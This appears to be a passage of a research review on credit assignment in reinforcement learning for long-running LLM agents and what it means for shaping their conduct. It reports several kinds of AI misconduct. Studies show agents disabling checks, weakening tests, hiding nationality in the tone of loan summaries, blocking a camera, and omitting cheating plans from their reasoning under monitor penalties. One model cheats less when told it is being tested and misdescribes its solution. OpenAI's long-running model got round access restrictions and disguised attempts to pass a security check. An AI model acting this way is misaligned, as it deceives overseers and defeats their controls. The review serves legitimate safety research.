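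The 7-billion-parameter model completed 83.6 per cent of ALFWorld tasks when trained with GRPO alone. This rose to 92.2 per cent when the model also wrote the judgements but they did not count as rewards. Counting them as rewards raised it to 95.3 per cent, so most of the gain came from having the agent assess its situation before acting.

An agent that judged all 50 steps of an attempt positively would earn 5 points from its own judgements and only 1 for success. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the judgements no weight at first, then introduced them gradually and phased them out near the end of training.

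The results for GRPO also differ widely between papers. This table shows success rates on the same tests with the same 7-billion-parameter model, as each new method's developers reported them:

| New method | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, new method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 77.6% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | 73.4% | 96.9% | 75.4% | 82.4% |
| Self-Guide | 83.6% | 95.3% | 65.6% | 80.5% |

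The GRPO agents in the GraphHCA paper outperformed Tan and colleagues' HCAPO agents on WebShop, so differences in training settings can be as large as the gains attributed to a new method.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* provides a more controlled comparison on ALFWorld. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with only whole-attempt credit reached 85.9 per cent, just below the 86.7 per cent reported for GiGPO. Step credit alone gave 84.6 per cent, and an equal mixture of the two gave 93.1 per cent. Giving step credit more weight when the model's response was more surprising raised this to 96.9 per cent. Shuffling those weights among the steps of each attempt reduced it to 88.5 per cent, so it mattered which steps got which weights.

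Finer credit evidently helps in such tasks, but whole-attempt credit can also do well. The experiment allowed up to 300 updates of 128 attempts, or 38,400 attempts in total. It used one training run per setting and reported results for the best saved version, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

### Credit from the model's own citations

A long search can produce more text than a model can use well at once. Agents commonly deal with this by writing a summary, discarding the earlier turns and continuing from the summary. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) at Meta also required the agent to cite the turns that had supplied important evidence. Their algorithm changes the GRPO advantage of the cited turns.

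An agent could simply cite everything, so the algorithm compares its citations with those in other attempts at the same question. It treats two searches as the same if they returned largely the same documents, and then applies these rules:

- If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a turn, it gets a large boost in the successful attempts.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite it, it gets no boost.
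- If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it, it can get a larger penalty.
- Any other cited turn in a successful attempt gets a moderate boost.

Suppose an agent is asked when the oldest bridge in an author's home town opened. It looks up the author in most attempts, but it goes on to look up the town only in the successful ones. The search for the author gets no boost because it also appears in failed attempts, while the search for the town gets a large one.

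Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, in which agents answer hard questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. They used two versions of Qwen3, a newer model from Alibaba, and measured the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Method | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 33.3% |
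| GiGPO | 26.1% | 38.2% |
| SUPO (summaries, but equal credit for every turn) | 32.1% | 36.9% |
| ECHO (keeps and credits turns that the agent selects) | 32.1% | 41.4% |
| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 47.0% |

SUPO is the most useful comparison for Self-Credit, because it also summarises but doesn't assign credit to particular turns. Self-Credit scored 8.5 points higher than SUPO with the smaller model and 10.1 points higher with the larger one, but the test had only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven or eight questions. The Self-Credit agents took 38 or 39 turns on average, which is more than is typical in ALFWorld but far fewer than the longest software tasks require.

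Citations worked well only when combined with the comparison between attempts. Without the larger penalty for turns cited only in failures, accuracy fell to 26.5 per cent with the smaller model and 34.9 per cent with the larger. The smaller model learned to search excessively and never settle on an answer, apparently because boosting cited turns had rewarded searching itself.

Yin and colleagues also trained Gemma4-E4B, a small model from Google, and tested it with live web access on two sets of research questions. On GAIA, the model answered 39.2 per cent of questions correctly when trained with Self-Credit and 34.3 per cent when trained with GRPO. On xBench-DeepSearch, the figures were 16.7 and 11.3 per cent.

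GiGPO scored 13.3 per cent on GAIA, well below GRPO and below the 23.4 per cent that the model scored without this training. On BrowseComp-Plus, agents trained with GiGPO also stopped early, after about 7 turns with the smaller Qwen3 model. These tests come from a paper proposing a rival method, and GiGPO might have done better with other settings. But the results give reason to doubt that gains in a simulated kitchen will carry over to web research, where two attempts rarely produce identical observations.

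### Agents that finish long tasks anyway

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model, acting as an agent, completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

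These figures are uncertain. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it did not consider its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 16 hours or takes any particular number of turns. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-horizon agents, reports that researchers dispute whether the trend extends to messier work outside such tests.

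Even so, the increase is large, while the published methods for assigning credit are either coarse or have worked mainly on short tasks. There are several possible explanations.

Pretraining gives a model a lot of knowledge before it receives any reward. The model may already be able to read an error message or search a file, so reinforcement learning only has to make good sequences of actions more common. Without any reinforcement learning on BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters answered 10.8 per cent of the questions, which is often enough for a group of attempts to include some successes. DeepSeek did not get meaningful improvements from its early, smaller models, which also suggests that the starting point matters. This is direct evidence that coarse credit can work when the model is already capable, although not for tasks that take people many hours.

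**Large numbers of attempts** can compensate for noisy credit, because the credit given to useless actions averages out. The ALFWorld result of 85.9 per cent with whole-attempt credit is direct evidence for this on short tasks. Running attempts in parallel saves time but not computation. At 500,000 tokens each, 38,400 attempts would produce about 19 billion tokens. A company could afford this more easily than a university, but public evidence doesn't show how many attempts the leading agents needed.

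Skills from short tasks may also transfer to long ones. An agent that learns to test its corrections on a 10-turn repair could use the same habit in a 200-turn project, even if its training never assigned credit across 200 turns. Yin and colleagues trained Gemma4-E4B on questions with a fixed set of web pages, and it then did better on different questions using the live web. This shows that skills can transfer between similar tasks, but it doesn't show whether they transfer from short tasks to much longer ones. Testing that would require training agents only on short tasks and then measuring them on work that takes people hours.

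Making each step slightly more reliable could greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. If every step has to succeed and mistakes are independent, raising reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent per step increases the chance of completing 100 steps from 37 to 90 per cent. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

A more reliable agent also earns rewards more often, so even GRPO has more successes to learn from. But these figures are calculated, not measured during long tasks, and they don't show what made the steps more reliable. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, so they don't need every step to succeed.

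**Better software around the model**, often called a harness, can help without changing how training assigns credit. A harness may run tests, retry failed commands or store notes that no longer fit in the model's input. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, but they consider it an open question how much the model and the harness each contribute. They also warn that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench came from weak tests or solutions that had leaked into training data.

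These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show how much each one contributes. The leading companies publish little about how they train their agents, so they may assign credit more finely than the published methods suggest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of 1,547 papers under-represents unpublished work in industry. Outsiders can measure how long a task an agent can complete, but they can't tell from this how its developers assigned credit during training.

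## What do these limits mean for shaping the conduct of long-running AI agents?

Training can select behaviour only by the consequences that affect the reward. The web shop agent's only reward depends on hidden tests, so two kinds of harm leave it unchanged. Some harms come after scoring has ended, such as the failure when the clocks change in October. Others happen during the attempt, but no test checks for them. For example, the tests still pass if the agent copies customers' addresses into a public log at step 20.

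Before either kind can affect training, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the agent's work and turn it into a new test. After the October failure, a developer could add a test that simulates a clock change, and the next version of the agent would learn from it. By then the current version may have made the same mistake in many other shops.

### How a passing result strengthens a shortcut

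Suppose the agent finds at step 35 that a check on postal addresses slows its work. It turns the check off and never turns it back on. The hidden tests cover delivery dates, so they pass. GRPO then gives the tokens that turned off the check the same positive advantage as the tokens that corrected the fault.

This credit would average out over many attempts if the shortcut didn't affect the result, but shortcuts often save effort that the agent can use to pass. Suppose half of all attempts take the shortcut, and 60 per cent of these pass, compared with 40 per cent of the others. In a simple kind of training where the model learns to imitate its successful attempts, each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 60/40. The share of attempts that use it rises from 50 to 60 per cent after one round and to 98 per cent after ten.

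More precise credit assignment would make this worse. A method that restarted the task just before and just after step 35 would correctly find that turning off the check makes a pass more likely, and would reward that step in particular. Credit assignment divides up whatever reward the designer chose, so it can't reveal that the reward left something out.

### Judging results or judging steps

Developers can respond by measuring results better or by judging the steps the agent takes to get them. The main argument for rewarding results is that they are easier to specify. A shop owner can state the right delivery date without knowing how to repair the code, but to grade step 12 she would have to know which of several hundred files was worth reading. Step graders also make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit, which is one reason DeepSeek gave for avoiding them. An agent rewarded for results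 can also find methods that no grader would have thought to reward.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun took the other side, arguing that AI systems should work through steps that people can understand and check. One reason was that the results of some important tasks, such as long-range forecasting, can't be measured in time. They also worried that systems optimised for results would learn to game the measures of those results. On this view, the freedom to find unexpected methods is dangerous because training over a long sequence of actions favours whichever sequence scores best, even if no overseer understands how it works.

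The evidence from school maths doesn't settle the matter because, as Uesato and colleagues warned, bad steps can more easily produce good-looking results in other subjects. In software repair and advice, they often can.

Step grading can also make it harder to tell whether an agent is improving. In their survey of long-horizon agents, Chen and colleagues observe that both training and evaluation are moving from final results to individual steps, and warn that the two may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If a trainer rewards an agent for running many tests and an evaluator also counts tests as a sign of care, an agent that runs pointless tests will look good to both.

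The disagreement over whether to judge steps or results partly depends on which mistakes are easier to catch. If a developer can measure almost everything that matters about the result, judging steps adds work and a new source of error. If important harms appear late or go unseen, but an expert would object to the steps that cause them, judging steps is safer. Developers also have to choose how far ahead the agent should look when it learns from its rewards, which neither position addresses.

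### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) shows why this second choice matters. It distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In the single-step kind, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In the multi-step kind, an undesired strategy earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary but none enough on its own. For example, an agent might weaken a test and later submit poor work that passes it.

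Step rewards alone don't prevent the multi-step kind, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds them up. In a given state s, an ordinary agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

An action that earns little now is still worth taking if it makes later rewards easier to get, and weakening a test does exactly that. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the second term and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

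r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the action and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without observing what the action leads to. Training treats each step as if it were the last, which is the same as setting γ to 0. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's predictions and is not rewarded for how they turn out.

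Under MONA, the pass at step 50 in the web shop would count only towards the final act of submitting the code. Reading files at step 5 would earn approval because an overseer can see why it helps. Turning off the address check at step 35 would earn only the approval the overseer gave it at the time. Even if she doesn't know that it is harmful, it gets no approval as long as she sees no good reason for it, and the later pass doesn't strengthen it. But if she thinks it is a sensible way to save time, MONA strengthens it like any other approved step.

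The formula is almost the same as Cheng and colleagues' formula with λ set to 0. They used a short horizon to help the agent find the highest-scoring policy sooner, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use one to steer the agent away from that policy, because it may be a hack when the reward is faulty.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" also proves a result about incentives, using diagrams that show how quantities influence each other. An ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its present state, immediate reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a hack for later, but it would still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

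### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. In the first two, both methods gave the same rewards for the same steps, but only the ordinary method let later rewards affect earlier steps. Each of these settings had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model.

In one task, a language model read a description of a simple programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. The first model then wrote a program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a number is prime. Ten tests that all use even numbers above 2 would be correct, but a program that always answers "no" would pass them all.

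The ordinary agent learned to do this. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on good held-out tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward and wrote better programs. The researchers ran training ten times with each method. They confirmed that agents under both methods tried the hack during training, so the MONA agent didn't avoid it merely because it never came across it.

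The researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, because without that instruction it was too good at these problems to improve much. They say this probably affected what it learned in subtle ways.

The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

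The ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant, labelled "accept" in the data, it described an income barely above expenses as a good sign. For an English applicant with identical finances, labelled "reject", it called the same margin extremely low. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't change. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

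The result shows that training on later rewards can produce a hidden code in an earlier step, but it is weak evidence that the monitor's penalty caused it. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary agent still used the hidden code. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box, but the agent could push one box in front of the camera and then get both into the hole. If this took 20 extra steps, the agent would lose 0.2 and gain 1 for the second box. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in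 one box as intended.

In this setting, the researchers also varied the quality of the overseer's foresight by calculating ideal approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, then adding random errors. With larger errors, an agent that looked only one step ahead could fail at the task, and agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well. Even with large errors, a range of horizons gave good performance without hacking. However, real overseers won't start with a correct policy from which to calculate approval, and their errors may be systematic, which would be harder to overcome than random ones.

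### Why approval must not depend on results

An overseer who is unsure whether a step is useful might want to try it and see. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this with the loan applications. After each rewriting, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and they used the quality of that decision as the approval. The hidden code returned, as the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality without any mention of it.

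They therefore rank ways for the overseer to decide what to approve by how much each depends on results. The safest is for her to imagine finishing the task herself and approve whatever would help her do it, but this limits the agent to plans she could carry out. They usually prefer that she judge how useful an action would be if the agent continued the task, without watching it continue, because plans are often easier to judge than to make. She could also consult better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market. But traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the agent would be cheating.

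Simulating the rest of the task is riskier, because the agent may learn to influence whoever completes it, as it did with the loans. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and judges the earlier steps by it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. As a middle course, a designer can count rewards for a fixed number of steps ahead and approval after that. In the camera task, longer horizons tended to improve performance but made the hack more common.

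### What a short horizon gives up

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because its overseer wouldn't have approved of it.

Suppose a familiar approach to a task succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and an odd one succeeds 90 per cent of the time but looks to the overseer as if it would work only 30 per cent of the time. An agent trained with MONA learns the familiar approach and fails 30 more times in every hundred than it would with the odd one. But if the odd approach gets its 90 per cent by fooling the tests, MONA has prevented a hack. The overseer can't tell these two cases apart in advance, so protecting against hacks also means losing some approaches that work better. That loss brings no benefit in Go, where the rules define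 winning exactly. It is easier to justify when the measure of success is unreliable and an unnoticed failure would be serious.

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming test, the agent could have written, in one step, a program that recognised each test case and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect, if designers keep steps small enough to judge. That could be hard with a very capable agent, which might do serious harm in a single step. MONA also removes only an incentive that training would otherwise create, so a model that has acquired undesirable aims in some other way could still pursue them over many steps.

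Another practical difficulty is the number of judgments required. Researchers have used 38,400 training attempts for much simpler tasks. At 50 steps each, that many attempts would require 1.92 million approvals. People could not give most of them, so another model would have to, and the agent might learn to exploit that model one step at a time.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They expected that, for the time being, developers could notice hacks and correct the rewards, and they wanted to study the method before it was needed. Their experiments are too small to show how MONA would work on a software task with a hundred turns.

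### Judging advice after its consequences

Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called RLHS, in which raters see simulated consequences of a model's advice before they judge it. Suppose a shopper asks whether a printer works with her old computer, and the assistant confidently says yes. A rater who judges the answer immediately may like it. If a simulation first shows the shopper unable to connect the printer, the rater will probably mark the answer down.

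Showing raters the consequences of a model's advice is meant to reduce sycophancy, where a model says what people want to hear. Raters who have to predict the consequences may rely on the advice itself, so a model can earn a high score by sounding reassuring. Showing them the consequences makes this less likely. It also lets the reward reflect late effects without anyone having to wait for them.

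Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for a single-step hack and warn that feedback based on consequences can bring back multi-step hacks, as it did with the loan applications. The two methods therefore protect against different failures. RLHS seems better suited to advice, where the assistant gives an answer and the user experiences the consequences, while MONA is better suited to an agent that takes many actions and could influence the evidence people later use to judge it. Neither would reveal the October failure unless the overseer thought of the clock change or the simulation included it.

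### Why penalising visible reasoning can hide misconduct

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. When a model is about to cheat, the plan often appears there. Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that having a monitor read the reasoning and penalise any plan to cheat can train a model to leave such plans out while it continues to cheat.

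To see how this can happen, suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts. It works honestly in 900 and passes 30 per cent of those. It cheats in the other 100 and always passes, but its reasoning mentions the plan in only 90 of them. A monitor cancels the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, and the model again learns to imitate its rewarded attempts. The announced cheating disappears after the first round. But the ratio of silent cheating to honest work rises by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, every round. After five rounds, 82 per cent of attempts involve cheating and the monitor detects none of it.

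Without the monitor, 98 per cent of attempts would involve cheating by then, but the cheating would be stated openly in the model's output nine times out of ten. In this example, the penalty slightly slows the spread of cheating but removes the developer's means of detecting it.

OpenAI has adopted a rule meant to avoid this. Its guidelines for reinforcement learning, published in September 2026, include hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also recommend penalising models that try to exploit their tests, so a grader may lower the reward for a model's actions but not for its reasoning.

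The rule is easy to break by mistake. The OpenAI post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes training in which graders had read the reasoning. OpenAI calls such grading one of the clearest risks to monitoring, because models may learn to write misleading reasoning. The post presents evidence that the accident did not make the models' reasoning less useful to monitors. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the post, mostly agreed with the analysis.

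Keeping reasoning away from graders doesn't fully solve the problem, since a model can also learn to disguise its actions. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different use for the monitor. When it detects a hack, training continues, but the resulting changes are confined to a separate set of the model's parameters, which developers delete after training. Because a detected hack isn't penalized, the model has less to gain from avoiding detection. Deleting the parameters could also prevent hacks the monitor missed, while still letting the model learn the intended task. So far, the researchers have tested this only with small models and simple monitors.

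All this makes a low rate of detected cheating hard to interpret. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the start-up Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8 per cent of cases across 25 scenarios, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8 per cent. The gap suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce reward hacking, at least in tests.

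But a model may behave differently when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on a single task, and calls it very tentative. In some other attempts, Fable 5.2 misdescribed its own solution so convincingly that peralice at first thought the grader had flagged it wrongly.

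### What went wrong with a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a model that the company had built to work unsupervised for very long periods and was using internally on a limited scale. When this model met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and reported back.

In one case, OpenAI had told the model to share its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got round the restrictions on its outside access to do so. In another case, a security check stopped it from obtaining other systems' private solutions to a problem, and it disguised its next attempt to get past the check. It told the user it was doing this and said so in its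 reasoning. If training had taught it to keep such plans out of its reasoning, the second case would have been harder to understand.

OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking actions one at a time is not enough, because a series of actions that each look acceptable can lead to an unacceptable outcome. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long attempts, and that training them to remember better helped them behave as intended for longer. Some misconduct over a long task may therefore come from forgotten instructions, and changing the reward for the final result would do little to correct it.

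OpenAI stopped using the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gave no detection rates, and the model may not have attempted the same things the second time. Still, penalties can train a model to evade detection, and a monitor that pauses work and alerts a person avoids that problem unless its verdicts are also used in training.

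This account shows that persistence can lead an agent to break rules, but it doesn't show that delayed or outcome-based rewards produced the persistence. OpenAI doesn't say how it rewarded the model. To find out whether such rewards produce this kind of persistence, a developer would have to train similar models with different rewards or horizons and compare how they respond to the same restrictions.

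Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the risks in a structured way before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was training such models without live internet access and testing during training how well monitors could detect unsafe behaviour. It said it could not yet fully rely on a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as intended, to prevent harm. These measures limit what an agent can do if its rewards have taught it the wrong thing.

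### Matching remedies to the effects of delay

A developer who wants to change what the rewards teach has several remedies for delay, and each can fail in its own way. The table's examples apply them to the web shop agent. Discounting seldom appears in the middle column because designers can set an agent's discount factor.

| Remedy | Effect of delay it treats | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier consequence:** test the code with a simulated clock change before scoring | Makes the cause clearer by leaving fewer acts in between. For people and animals, it also limits the loss of value from waiting. | Many effects can't come sooner, and the early version may differ from the real one. |
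| **Intermediate signal:** reward each visible test that passes | Gives more frequent feedback and helps to show which step mattered. | The agent may pursue the signal instead of the result, as pigeons and pigs did with signals and tokens for food. |
| **Stated rule:** tell the agent never to leave a check turned off | Makes the cause clear without any need to learn it from outcomes. | The rule may be wrong or incomplete, and the agent may forget it or work around it. |
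| **Learned predictor:** train a network to estimate the chance of passing after each step | Gives more frequent feedback and moves credit to the step that changed the prediction. | It predicts only the outcomes in its training data, and the agent may learn to exploit its errors. |
| **Overseer's forecast:** reward each step for how useful an overseer expects it to be, as in MONA | Gives feedback at every step and leaves no doubt about which step earned it. The overseer considers the future, so the agent's own discounting matters less. | The agent misses good methods that the overseer can't foresee, and may learn to mislead her within a step. |
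| **Simulated outcome:** show raters a simulated month of orders before they judge the repair, as in RLHS | Brings a late effect into the reward and links it to the work that caused it. | The simulation may leave out the effect that matters, and the agent may learn to influence what it shows. |
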